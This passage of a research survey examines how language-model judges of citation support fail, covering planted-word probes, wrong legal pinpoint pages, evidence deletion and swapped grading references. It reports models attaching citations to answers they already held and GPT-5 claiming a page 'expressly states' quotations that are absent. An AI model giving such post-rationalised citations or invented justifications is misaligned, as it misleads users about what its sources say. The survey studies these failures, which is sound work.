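The experiments didn't include a neutral sentence, with neither the answer nor the query's words, to show the effect of inserting text alone. This matters a little because padding a low-graded passage while keeping its meaning also tended to raise its grade. But padding can't explain the gap between Gemma and Qwen on the same kind of sentence. All the results come from variants of a single prompt. The models may have seen the original passages and human grades in training, but they can't have memorised grades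 for the altered versions.

Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, ran a similar test with larger models on queries from the same two collections, and the effect almost disappeared. They inserted the query or its keywords, up to three times, into unrelated passages and into scrambled words. GPT-4o gave a 2 or a 3 to at most 1% of these, and Llama-3.1-8B to at most 3%. The choice of passages probably explains part of the difference from the Gemma result. Tamber and Lin picked theirs at random from millions, while the other study used non-relevant passages that search systems had retrieved for the query, so many would have been near the topic already. Tamber and Lin also report only grades of 2 and above, so a rise from 0 to 1 would not appear in their figures.

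GPT-4o was more resistant in two separate studies, which suggests that this weakness shrinks as models improve. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and none of these groups tested a leading 2026 model on passages with inserted words.

### Moving a citation with four words

Planted words can also mislead a model that is choosing citations for its own answer. Wallat and colleagues, who devised the test, call a citation post-rationalised if the model attaches it to an answer it already had. Such a citation is not faithful, even if it is correct, meaning that the cited text supports the statement.

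They reasoned that if a citation is faithful and the answer stays the same, adding irrelevant material should not move the citation. They took phrases such as "Emperor penguin", usually two to four tokens (words or parts of words) long, from Command R+'s answers and appended them to other documents. Besides the 57% for documents the model had rated relevant but not cited, they found 55% for documents it had cited for something else and 12% for random documents.

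Khan and Bhuyan used a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Step by step, the Heath Ledger case went like this:

1. The model received the question of who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, with five retrieved passages. The prompt told it to use only those passages and to end every sentence with exactly one citation. It named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, the article about him.
2. A program took four consecutive words from that sentence, choosing the run with the most characters, and appended them to a passage that the model had not cited. Here it appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to passage 4, the plot summary of a Batman cartoon.
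3. The model answered again. The program found the new sentence that best matched the old one and checked its citation. The model still named Ledger but now cited passage 4, although passage 1 was in front of it, unchanged.

A citation might also move for reasons unrelated to the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore compare each result with a run on the same context without those words, and subtract:

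*attributable rate = share citing the altered passage with the words − share citing it without them*

How much the subtraction matters depends on where the words go. They tried three kinds of passage, with these results for the base model on Natural Questions:

| Passage that receives the words | Cited without the words | Cited with the words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved, but not cited for the claim | 0 of 371 | 52 of 371 | +14.0 points |
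| Swapped in from a different question | 0 of 371 | 40 of 371 | +10.8 points |
| Already cited for another sentence | 69 of 69 | 58 of 69 | −15.9 points |

The zero in the first row follows from the design, because removing the four words restores the original context exactly and the model, which always picks the most probable next token, repeats its original answer. The second row needed new runs because a strange passage might attract a citation by itself. That happened in only 17 of 7,625 runs across all the models and question sets.

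The raw rate in the last row can mislead because it counts a citation of the altered passage anywhere in the answer, and the model had already cited that passage. Without the control, 58 out of 69 would look like an 84% rate of post-rationalisation. Counting only citations for the claim in question gives 9 out of 69, which is 13.0 points above the control.

The two studies' results on Natural Questions are similar for unrelated documents (12% and 10.8%) but very different for retrieved ones (57% and 14.0%). One possible reason is that Command R+ could attach several documents to a phrase, and so add the altered document without dropping the original, while Qwen had to choose one.

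### Whether planted words are weak testimony

After the change, the cartoon summary does contain "Heath Ledger plays the", so a model told to answer only from the passages may be following instructions when it cites that summary. Khan and Bhuyan raise this objection themselves and suggest checking a sample of the moved citations by hand, which they did not do.

The objection is stronger for some phrases than for others. "Emperor penguin" is not an assertion, but the four-word rule could pick "Moreau designed the Calder" from the Calder Bridge claim. At the end of the passage on repainting, that fragment gives a reader a slight reason to believe that Moreau designed the bridge, but no reason to believe the date.

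Even if the fragment counts as evidence, it is much worse evidence than the passage it replaced. The model could give only one citation per sentence, and the original source was still available. A model that compared how well the two supported the sentence would keep citing the article that says Ledger played the Joker in Christopher Nolan's film, not a broken phrase at the end of a cartoon plot. The objection better explains why a model might add a citation than why it would switch.

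The rate fell from 14.0 to 10.8% on Natural Questions and from 14.8 to 7.6% on HAGRID, another Wikipedia set, when the claims and planted words stayed the same but the surrounding passage came from a different question. The planted words therefore attract more citations when the passage is already on topic. This is consistent with a model that adds up surface matches, but also with a reader who finds "Heath Ledger plays the" more believable in a text about the Joker.

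A better test would plant a sentence that can't be testimony, like the one about goldfish and word grouping. Neither group ran that version on a model choosing citations. The control also removes the planted words instead of replacing them with four unrelated ones, and the words always go at the end of the passage, so some of the effect could come from any odd fragment in that position.

### Agents trained on correct answers

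Khan and Bhuyan used the same probe to compare the base model with the three search agents trained from it. The table gives the percentage of claims whose citation moved to a retrieved passage that the model had not cited for that claim:

| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
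| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

No agent did reliably better than the base model. R-Search did worse on all four sets, and its 3.0-point rise on RAGTruth was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. R-Search's reward also credits search steps but, like the other two agents' rewards, doesn't depend on which passage a sentence cites. Rewards that score citations directly are a separate case.

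The seven-point detection limit is coarse for rates this low. A seven-point drop would halve the rate on Natural Questions and is impossible on RAGTruth, where the base rate is only 2.9%. The 95% interval for Search-R1's change on Natural Questions runs from −6.9 to +4.2 points, so a substantial improvement there remains possible. The study does rule out that answer-only training nearly eliminated the problem.

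It also tested the agents outside their training conditions, giving them five fixed passages and one turn when they had learned to search over several turns. Search-R1 answered "I don't know" to 42% of the Natural Questions items, against 30% for the base model, so the two sets of claims aren't quite the same. It didn't include a model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, which would be needed to attribute the result to the reward.

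### Changing the evidence instead

If a cited passage produced an answer, changing the relevant fact in the passage should change the answer. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested this by replacing a value, usually a date, throughout the retrieved passages and asking the question again. In one case, the edited passages gave 1866 as the start of the Seljuk Empire, but the model answered 1037, the true date, and still cited two of the passages.

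Across six open models, 1.2 to 15.7% of classifiable answers kept the original value. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate rose with size, from 1.2% at 0.5 billion parameters to 13.3% at 14 billion. Larger models store more facts, so they can answer more questions from memory. In the four models that cited regularly, 89 to 100% of these answers from memory carried a citation, about the same share as for answers taken from the passages.

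These rates are lower than the 12 to 57% for Command R+, but the two tests measure different things. Planting words detects citations that the model attaches without good support, while editing a fact detects answers that it gives without using the passage. The rate from fact editing is also easy to inflate. Abbas and colleagues at first edited the text of the passages but not their titles, so the true year still appeared in headings such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Fixing this cut the rate for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen from 18.7 to 8.2%. Moving the date further from the true one also raises the rate. The same model kept its original answer in 4.6% of cases when the date moved by two to five years, and in 16.3% when it moved by more than a century. A model should reject an absurd date, so the lower figure is the better estimate of how often it ignores its sources.

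In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked for the mechanism behind citation inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave the model simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, with either a document that answered the question or an unrelated one. They then copied internal activations from one run into the other to see which of them changed the model's tendency to cite. The activation at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to switch citing on or off, even though the question was identical in both runs. They conclude that the model marks a name as present in the document and relies heavily on that mark when it decides whether to cite. The model's state at the answer mattered less.

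That would explain why planted names attract citations. But the unrelated documents lacked both the name and the answer, so the comparison can't distinguish matching a name from finding evidence. Distinguishing them would require a third document that mentions Uganda without giving its capital.

### Judges of support

None of these experiments directly tests a judge of support. A relevance judge has no claim to check, and a model choosing citations has to pick among several passages for an answer it has just written. A judge of support gets a claim and a passage and only has to decide whether the passage supports the claim. This setup might make the judge more careful, or it might make matching words easier, because the claim already contains the answer string.

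The closest evidence on such judges is mostly observational. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) lists high word overlap among the features that push language models towards the verdict "entailment", even when the text is neutral or contradicts the hypothesis. In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a verifier with one billion parameters and sorted its mistakes by cause. On general claims, the most common mistake was accepting a claim because its words matched, which happened in 5.3% of all examples. On scientific claims, it was rejecting a claim because the document didn't spell out every detail. They inferred these causes by examining the errors and did not test whether changing the words would change the verdict.

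Some verifiers use more than word overlap. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) compares scientific claims with evidence that supports or refutes them. The share of words in common was nearly the same for both groups (0.064 and 0.055), so a word matcher could hardly separate them. The verifier still gave supported claims an average support probability of 0.83 and refuted claims 0.50, although 0.50 is high when the evidence contradicts the claim. A passage that neither supports nor refutes the claim, such as the wrong page of the right court judgment, may be even harder to reject.

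Abbas and colleagues also ran trained entailment models on their edited passages. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, none of the passages cited for answers from memory contained the value in the answer, while 96.5% of the passages cited for answers from the context did. A working verifier should separate the two groups easily. One entailment model gave the unsupported answers from memory an average score of 0.33 and the answers from the context 0.21, and it ranked them no better than chance. Three other entailment models did about as badly.

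Abbas and colleagues attribute this to models picking passages that agree with what they have written. That can't be the whole reason, because the edit had removed the remembered value from every passage. More likely, the verifier overlooked a wrong date in a passage that otherwise fitted the answer. It also gave low scores to answers that did match their passages, which suggests that it was a poor judge of these texts in general, as well as a lenient one.

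## Experiments that keep the topic and take away the support

Planting words in a text shows how much credit a judge gives to words alone. An experimenter can also test a judge of support directly, by taking a citation that supports its claim and replacing the cited text with another on the same subject.

Legal citations suit this design because many of them include a specific page number. In "*Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC*, 217 F.R.D. 309, 322", the case begins on page 309 of volume 217 of a series of court reports, and page 322, which lawyers call the pinpoint, should support the lawyer's statement. Changing the pinpoint still leads the reader to the right case, with the same parties and area of law, but usually to a page about a different point.

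### The right case and the wrong page

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, used pinpoints to test thirteen language models. The citations came from two collections: CLERC, which consists of US court opinions, and BriefMe, which consists of briefs that lawyers filed with the Supreme Court. Verma kept only citations that offer a case as direct support for a legal rule, treated the originals as sound, and corrupted them at three levels:

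| Level | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | The citation now leads to a case from an unrelated document | The lawyer's statement |
| Medium | The citation now leads to another case cited earlier in the same document | The statement and its legal setting |
| Hard | Only the pinpoint page | The statement, the case and usually the legal issue |

BriefMe doesn't include the text before each citation, so it has no medium level. For each citation, the model received the citing paragraph and the text of the cited page, or the whole opinion if the citation gave no page. It answered yes or no and gave a reason.

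Verma ran GPT-5.4 both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which makes fourteen configurations. The table shows percentages for seven of them. "Caught" is the share of corrupted citations that the model rejected, so the false acceptance rate is 100 minus that figure.

| Model | Wrong case caught, opinions | Wrong page caught, opinions | False rejection, opinions | Wrong page caught, briefs | False rejection, briefs |
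|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8 | 60.6 | 34.9 | 79.6 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.6 | 38.4 | 11.2 | 51.5 | 16.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.6 | 55.5 | 11.6 | 77.0 | 14.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.6 | 48.5 | 15.6 | 64.0 | 14.6 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8 | 59.8 | 13.1 | 82.0 | 14.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2 | 36.5 | 4.1 | 54.0 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7 | 56.3 | 11.0 | 82.7 | 11.9 |

The others were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.6, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. Across all fourteen configurations, the models caught 93 to 100% of the easy corruptions and, on court opinions, 74 to 93% of the medium ones. They caught only 37 to 61% of wrong pages on opinions and 52 to 83% on briefs. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's rate by 11 points on opinions and 18 on briefs, and slightly lowered false rejections.

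The models differ partly in strictness. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted the most wrong pages on opinions but rejected the fewest good citations, while GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages but rejected over a third of the good citations. Neither is very useful as it stands, and even the better balanced models would need a person to check their results. At its rates for opinions, GPT-5.4 with reasoning would catch 3 of the 5 wrong pages in a document with 95 good citations, and would also flag about 12 of the good ones.

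Topic seems to matter even in the rare misses at the easy level. In one, a brief quotes *Wesberry v. Sanders*, in which the Supreme Court ruled on courts' power to review congressional districts. The random replacement was *Bartlett v. Strickland*, a case about districts under the Voting Rights Act. The model accepted it, even though *Bartlett* doesn't contain the quotation and concerns a different legal question.

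### GPT-5's reasons for accepting wrong pages

Verma also read the reasons that GPT-5 gave when it accepted a wrong page. In one example, a court opinion cites a decision about securities in a Trump casino for the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, under which clear warnings can keep an optimistic forecast from being misleading. The opinion quotes the words "statements must be analyzed in context" from page 364 of the decision. Verma changed the pinpoint to page 371, which describes the competition among Atlantic City's casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation because, it wrote, the text "explicitly says" that a court must consider a misrepresentation in context. It also put a whole sentence to that effect in quotation marks, but the sentence does not appear on page 371.

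In about two-thirds of its misses, GPT-5 gave a reason of this kind, claiming that the page "expressly states" something it doesn't. Most of the hard examples include a quotation from the cited case. In 92% of those that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words weren't on the page, so an ordinary text search would have caught the error. In the other 8%, they were, and GPT-5 may have been right to accept some of those citations.

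Verma attributes the misses to topic matching. Two pages of one case concern the same dispute, and often the same statute or doctrine, and GPT-5 treated that as enough. But some of the "invented" wording suggests another explanation, that a model that remembers what a case says might accept any page of it. GPT-5 claimed to have found, on a page from *SEC v. Chenery*, that an agency need not justify its decision "in any particular manner or with artistic refinement". The Supreme Court did write that in *Chenery*, but five pages after the page GPT-5 had been given. GPT-5 could have remembered the words from training, or taken some of them from the paragraph under review, which was also in the prompt. Verma didn't test either possibility.

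### A prompt that asks for a check of the page

Verma then wrote a stricter prompt. It tells the model to look for any quoted words in the text, to judge this page and not the case as a whole, and to distinguish a shared topic from support. It also warns against claiming that a page "expressly states" something unless the words are there, and it includes an example of a wrong page from the right case. Every configuration caught more wrong pages with this prompt, and every one rejected more good citations. Three models show how much the exchange varied:

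| Model and collection | Wrong page caught, before | After | False rejection, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, opinions | 38.4 | 66.2 | 11.2 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4.1, briefs | 51.5 | 87.0 | 16.1 | 30.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, opinions | 36.5 | 51.5 | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, briefs | 54.0 | 77.3 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, opinions | 59.2 | 77.9 | 11.9 | 36.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, briefs | 74.8 | 91.0 | 12.0 | 36.7 |

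Verma's conclusion that the prompt made models more suspicious overall, and not more selective, seems too harsh. If a model had turned a random share of its acceptances into rejections, its false rejection rate would have risen by more than its detection rate, because it had been accepting a larger share of the good citations than of the bad ones. But on opinions, Claude Opus 4.6's detection rate rose by 15 points and its false rejection rate by only 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash fits Verma's description better, since its false rejections tripled.

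GPT-5 improved by 14.1 points on passages with a verbatim quotation and by 10.5 points on those without one, so the prompt did more than trigger a search for quoted words. But these gains may not carry over fully to new citations, because Verma designed the prompt after studying errors on the same test set. The prompt's example of a wrong page is a reworded version of one of GPT-5's misses.

### How far to trust the labels

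The labels come from the way Verma built the examples, and people checked only a few. Three legal analysts each labelled 23 citations per collection. They agreed with the intended labels 88% of the time on opinions and 84% on briefs, although one analyst agreed only 77% and 70% of the time. The check is also less direct because the analysts received the whole cited opinion, whereas the models saw only the cited page. Of the briefs that all three analysts labelled, the appendix counts seven as medium examples, a level that collection doesn't have.

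If some of the "wrong" pages do support the statement, a perfect judge would score below 100%. On opinions, the gap between the best model's 61% and 100% is too large for label errors to explain most of it. On briefs, the best models caught 82 to 83% of wrong pages, about as often as the analysts agreed with the labels, so there may be little room to improve. BriefMe also has only 145 citations with a pinpoint, so a score of 82% has a margin of error of at least six points either way.

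In an even smaller test, Verma replaced the cited case with one that it distinguishes or criticises. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 91% of the swaps to distinguished cases and 81% of the swaps to criticised cases without rejecting any good citations, compared with 56% of wrong pages on opinions. These results don't support Verma's suggestion that such swaps may be even harder to detect than wrong pages, but the percentages are rough because each set had only 17 to 37 citations.

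Wrong pages were also hard to catch in a separate benchmark. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted several kinds of error in excerpts from real briefs and had GPT-5 check them as an agent that could search legal databases. It found 95.2% of the misquotations and 83.2% of the misrepresented holdings, but only 52.8% of the wrong pages. That is close to the 55.5% that GPT-5 scored on Verma's opinions, but here the agent had to find the page itself, and Liu and colleagues blame some of its failures on free databases that lack page numbers. The agent's overall recall of 84.4% and F1 score of 55.0% also imply that only about four in ten of its flags were correct.

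### Deleting the sentences a verdict rests on

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, removed the support from within a document instead of switching to another page. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The model receives a claim and a set of numbered sentences. It returns a verdict (supported, refuted or not enough information) and the numbers of the sentences it relied on.
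2. A program deletes those sentences.
3. The model judges the same claim on the sentences that are left.
4. The program deletes whatever the model cites this time, and so on until there have been four deletions.

They used only claims whose correct label is supported or refuted. A model that depends on the evidence should give that label at first and switch to "not enough information" once the evidence has gone. Let *a₀* be the share of claims on which the model gives the original correct label before any deletion, and *aᵣ* the share on which it still gives that label after *r* deletions. The three measures are:

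- *immediate sensitivity* = 1 − *a₁* / *a₀*
- *end-state retention* = 1 − *a₄* / *a₀*
- *ideal offset* = 1 − (*a₁* + *a₂* + *a₃* + *a₄*) / 4

Higher scores are better on all three measures. This makes "end-state retention" a confusing name, because a high score means the model retained few of its verdicts. On FEVER, GPT-4o-mini labelled 87.2% of the claims correctly with the full document. It still gave the same label on 39.3% after one deletion and on 19.0% after four, so it scored 54.9% for immediate sensitivity and 78.2% for end-state retention. Over the four rounds, it kept the label on an average of 28.7% of the claims, which gave an ideal offset of 71.3%.

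Deng and colleagues tested four models on FEVER and on three specialised sets of claims about science (SciFact), climate (Climate-FEVER) and COVID-19 (Check-COVID). Each cell gives immediate sensitivity, then end-state retention.

| Dataset | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 54.9 / 78.2 | 75.2 / 98.3 | 67.0 / 95.5 | 43.8 / 67.9 |
| SciFact | 62.8 / 99.1 | 76.3 / 97.8 | 73.6 / 99.8 | 47.7 / 93.3 |
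| Climate-FEVER | 75.1 / 96.6 | 73.7 / 96.8 | 79.7 / 100 | 37.1 / 72.9 |
| Check-COVID | 66.3 / 97.4 | 70.9 / 96.4 | 68.9 / 99.7 | 44.7 / 92.8 |

The models kept between 20% and 63% of their correct verdicts after the program deleted the sentences they had cited. One claim was that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. After the program deleted the sentence that supports this claim, the model gave the same verdict and cited a different sentence, which doesn't support it.

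### Training on pairs with and without the evidence

As a remedy, Deng and colleagues propose a training method called REAL (Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning). Each FEVER claim appears twice in the training data. In one copy, the model sees the full set of sentences *S* and should return the correct label *l* and the evidence sentences *E*. In the other, the evidence is missing, and the model should return "not enough information" (NEI) and cite nothing. For a claim *c*, training minimises the sum of two terms:

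*L* = −log *P*(*l*, *E* | *c*, *S*) − log *P*(NEI, no evidence | *c*, *S* without *E*)

The second term does harm if the shortened document still contains evidence that the annotators didn't mark. To reduce this risk, Deng and colleagues had three other language models search each document for further evidence, and added to *E* the sentences that a majority of the models found.

The results for Llama-3.1-8B on FEVER were:

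| Version | Correct labels, full document | Immediate sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 83.1 | 43.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2 | 10.8 |
| REAL | 95.7 | 99.1 |

REAL also raised the immediate sensitivity of Qwen2.5-7B from 60.0% to 99.0%. The Llama version scored 92% to 96% on the three specialised sets, even though it was trained only on FEVER.

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model much more likely to keep its verdict after the evidence was removed. Deng and colleagues attribute this to memory, but a simpler explanation is that they had left out all claims whose correct label is "not enough information". Ordinary fine-tuning therefore included no examples with that answer, and the model could learn that the answer is always one of the other two.

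The same omission makes it hard to know what the model learned from REAL. REAL removes evidence in the test just as it did in training, and nobody gave the model a document that had never supported the claim. The model might reject a wrong page from the right case, or it might only have learned to notice when an article lacks an expected sentence. It was also less accurate on Climate-FEVER, labelling 74.9% of claims correctly, compared with 84.5% after ordinary fine-tuning.

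### Memory as a rival explanation

Deng and colleagues conclude that the models were relying on parametric knowledge. For example, a model might accept a document on Berlin's nightlife as support for the claim that Berlin is Germany's capital because it has already learned that fact. Its verdicts would look the same as those of a model that matches topics, because most bad citations are on topic and most claims that people cite sources for are true.

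The deletion results are weaker evidence for memory than they appear, because in many cases the model may have kept its verdict when the remaining text still supported it. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a document often supports a claim in several places. The program also deletes only what the model cites, and on FEVER the models cited just 65 to 70% of the sentences that annotators had marked as evidence.

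The later rounds support this reading. A judge that answers from memory should keep its verdicts as more sentences are deleted, yet most of the models eventually changed theirs. On SciFact, GPT-4o-mini kept 37% of its correct verdicts after one deletion but only 1% after four, as one would expect if the evidence ran out gradually. Memory could still contribute if the model needs an on-topic sentence to cite before it gives a definite verdict. The strongest evidence for memory comes from FEVER, where GPT-4o-mini kept 22% of its correct verdicts to the end and Llama kept 32%. FEVER's claims come from Wikipedia, which language models recall well.

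Deng and colleagues also recorded which neurons were most active when the model judged claims from a text and when it judged them from general knowledge with no text. The two sets overlapped by 73.3%, and the researchers take the neurons specific to the second condition as a sign that the model was using memory. But any two prompts that differ this much in length and wording would probably activate some different neurons, and high activity doesn't show that a neuron affects the verdict. On most of the datasets, each deletion also moved the model's internal state closer to its state with no text. This would be likely under either explanation, since each deletion makes the prompt more like the one without a text. REAL-trained models moved less, which is harder to explain by the change in the prompt.

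In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) largely avoid the problem of leftover evidence. They gave judges 300 real-world claims twice, once with the evidence that annotators had collected and once with only passages written for other claims on related topics. With the collected evidence, Qwen 3.5 9B reached a definite verdict on 203 claims and the 27B version on 146. With only the related passages, they did so on 43 and 21. These rates of unsupported verdicts are much lower than the deletion test suggests, though the models and claims also differ.

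27 of those 43 verdicts and 17 of those 21 matched the correct label. A judge that only matched topics could not tell true claims from false ones, so its verdicts should be right about as often as guesses. The larger model did clearly better than guessing, which suggests that it used memory or clues in the wording of the claims. Pavlíček and colleagues caution that a related passage can sometimes bear on the claim, so not all of these verdicts are errors.

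### Experiments that vary what the judge believes

To test memory directly, an experimenter has to find out which claims the judge already accepts as true and compare them with claims it doesn't. McKenna, Li and colleagues did this with entailment pairs in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023). They kept the hypothesis and the names but replaced the verb phrase in the text with a random one, so that the text no longer entailed the hypothesis. For example, "George Bush resided in Texas" doesn't entail "George Bush is a politician from Texas". They also asked each model separately whether the hypothesis was true.

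LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were about twice as likely to wrongly answer "entailment" when they judged the hypothesis true. Shared names can't explain this, because the text and hypothesis share names whether or not the model judged the hypothesis true. In a hand check, about 10% of the altered texts entailed the hypothesis by accident, which is too few to explain the doubling unless nearly all of them were paired with hypotheses the models judged true. This is the clearest evidence that memory causes false acceptance, but the models are very old.

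More recent models show a similar tendency when they grade answers. A grader normally receives a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and marks whether the candidate agrees with the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the reference with a wrong answer and told thirteen judges to grade by it anyway. These are the percentages of correct grades on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the new reference was a random answer of the same type:

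| Judge | Original reference | Swapped reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen-3-30B with reasoning | 99.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 |

Random references can be absurd, and a judge might reasonably treat them as mistakes. With plausible wrong answers as references, GPT-4o's accuracy on the same set fell less, from 99.1% to 77.1%. When Lee and colleagues took questions that a judge had got wrong and used its own wrong answers as the references, the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. The judges could therefore follow a changed reference, but had difficulty when it conflicted with their own answers.

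Most of the errors were false rejections, in which the judge rejected a candidate that matched the reference because both contradicted its memory. The experiment therefore shows that memory can override a text, but it is weaker evidence of how often memory makes a judge accept an unsupported claim. GPT-5's small losses suggest that stronger models have largely overcome this conflict. *Task Matters* (2025) warns that the risk may grow in GPT-5.2, but bases this on how conflicting text affected the model in other tasks, not on a test of the model as a judge.

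### Conflicts between memory and evidence

Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, measured how fact-checking models settle such conflicts. In their PAVE test, a model first judges each claim several times before seeing any evidence. PAVE then sorts the claims into four groups, based on whether the model was right and whether it gave the same verdict every time.

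If the model had been right, it then received evidence that GPT-4o had altered to point the other way, either by changing names or by reversing the meaning. The persistence rate is how often it kept its correct verdict. If the model had been wrong, it received the real evidence, and the correction rate is how often it changed to the correct verdict. These are the percentages for claims on which the model had given the same verdict every time:

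| Model | Persistence against altered evidence | Correction by real evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.7 | 40.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 71.6 | 26.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.3 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.6 | 29.8 |
| Phi-4 | 49.4 | 42.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 24.7 |
| Llama3-8B | 30.0 | 30.8 |

Sun and colleagues combine the two rates into a margin, persistence plus correction minus 1, and rank DeepSeek-V3 first and Llama3-8B last. That ranking measures how well a model arrives at the truth, which suits a fact-checker that may come across forged documents and should sometimes rely on its memory over the text. But a citation checker has to report what the text supports, so persistence is a failure. DeepSeek-V3 kept its own answer against the text in 72% of these cases and would make a poor citation checker, while Llama3-8B followed the text most often.

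All seven models kept most of their consistent errors even when the real evidence contradicted them, which is bad by either standard. Memory can't fully explain this, because Llama3-8B changed its verdict 70% of the time when given altered evidence but only 31% of the time when given real evidence, and it had been equally consistent beforehand in both cases. A likely cause of the difference is that GPT-4o's altered passages contradict the verdict plainly, whereas real evidence about claims from sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact can be long and indirect.

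Results on recent news support the same conclusion. Sun and colleagues collected 3,995 true claims about events after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have remembered the events. For each model, Sun and colleagues kept the claims it had judged wrongly without a text. Given the evidence, Llama3-8B corrected 95% of its consistent errors and Phi-4 only 24%. Llama3-8B's high score doesn't prove that it read carefully, because every claim was true and a judge that accepted everything would score 100%.

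### Telling topic matching from memory

The two causes predict the same verdict for an on-topic text that doesn't support a well-known truth, which is the case that most studies test. Other combinations of claim and text can separate them:

| Claim | Text | Topic matching predicts | Memory predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and well known | On topic, no support | Accept | Accept |
| True and well known | Unrelated | Reject | Accept |
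| False, and the judge knows it | On topic, no support | Accept | Reject |
| About invented people or places | On topic, no support | Accept | Reject |

Verma's easy corruptions are close to the second row. The legal statement is as true as before, but the cited case is unrelated, and the models rejected nearly all of these citations. They evidently don't accept a citation just because the statement is good law. But a model may also have learned in training what a particular case decided, which would lead it to reject a citation when the case changes and accept one when only the page changes. This is the pattern Verma found. Hiding the case names or using opinions issued after the model's training would help rule this out.

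For the last row, experimenters can adapt a control from McKenna and colleagues, who replaced the names in an entailed pair with others of the same type. "India exports tons of rice" became a sentence about Helsinki and Granny Smith apples. The text still entailed the hypothesis, but the model could no longer recall the fact. The same swap would work on an on-topic text that doesn't support its claim. The Calder Bridge passages don't need the swap because no model can recall facts about Ines Moreau, so a judge that accepts the passage about the Institution of Engineers can't be relying on recalled facts about her.

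The causes may also work together, with memory leading a judge to accept less support from a text on the right topic. GPT-5 may be an example. It followed almost every swapped reference in Lee and colleagues' test, where the text explicitly gave a different answer, but missed 45% of the wrong pages on Verma's court opinions, where the page usually didn't address the point. A model might still use memory to fill a gap in a text even if it no longer lets memory override a plain contradiction. Nobody has yet run all four rows on the same judge. The newest commercial models in these experiments are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

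## Benchmarks in which people judged the support

An experimenter who swaps a page or deletes a sentence knows which citations should fail, but has also chosen how they fail. To measure how often verifiers err on the citations that language models actually produce, people have to read the sources and label each citation. Researchers have mostly collected such labels to test whether a program can replace the human labelers.

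### How ALCE scores citations

Many automatic citation scores follow ALCE, a benchmark that Gao, Yen and colleagues introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023). A system receives a question and a set of 100-word passages, and writes an answer in which each sentence cites up to three of them. An entailment model then makes every decision about support. Let φ(*T*, *s*) be 1 if the model decides that text *T* entails sentence *s*, and 0 otherwise. For a sentence *s* that cites the passages *C*:

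- The *citation recall* of *s* is 1 if *C* is not empty and φ(*C*, *s*) = 1, with the cited passages joined into one text. Otherwise it is 0.
- A citation *c* is *irrelevant* if φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1. In other words, it doesn't support the sentence alone, and the other citations do so without it.
- The *citation precision* of *c* is 1 if the sentence has a recall of 1 and *c* is not irrelevant. Otherwise it is 0.

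The answer's recall is the average over its sentences, and its precision is the average over its citations. Suppose a system writes these three sentences from the Calder Bridge passages:

1. "Ines Moreau designed the Calder Bridge, which opened in 1931", citing the passages on the city's choice and the technical college.
2. "Floods held up the work, and the bridge carries two lanes", citing the passages on the 1934 opening and the repainting.
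3. "Moreau won a prize for her history of the bridge", citing the passage on the Institution of Engineers.

| Sentence | Cited passage | Supports the sentence alone? | Do the other citations suffice? | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | City's choice | Yes | No | 1 |
| 1 | Technical college | No | Yes | 0 |
| 2 | 1934 opening | No | No | 1 |
| 2 | Repainting | No | No | 1 |
| 3 | Institution of Engineers | No | No | 0 |

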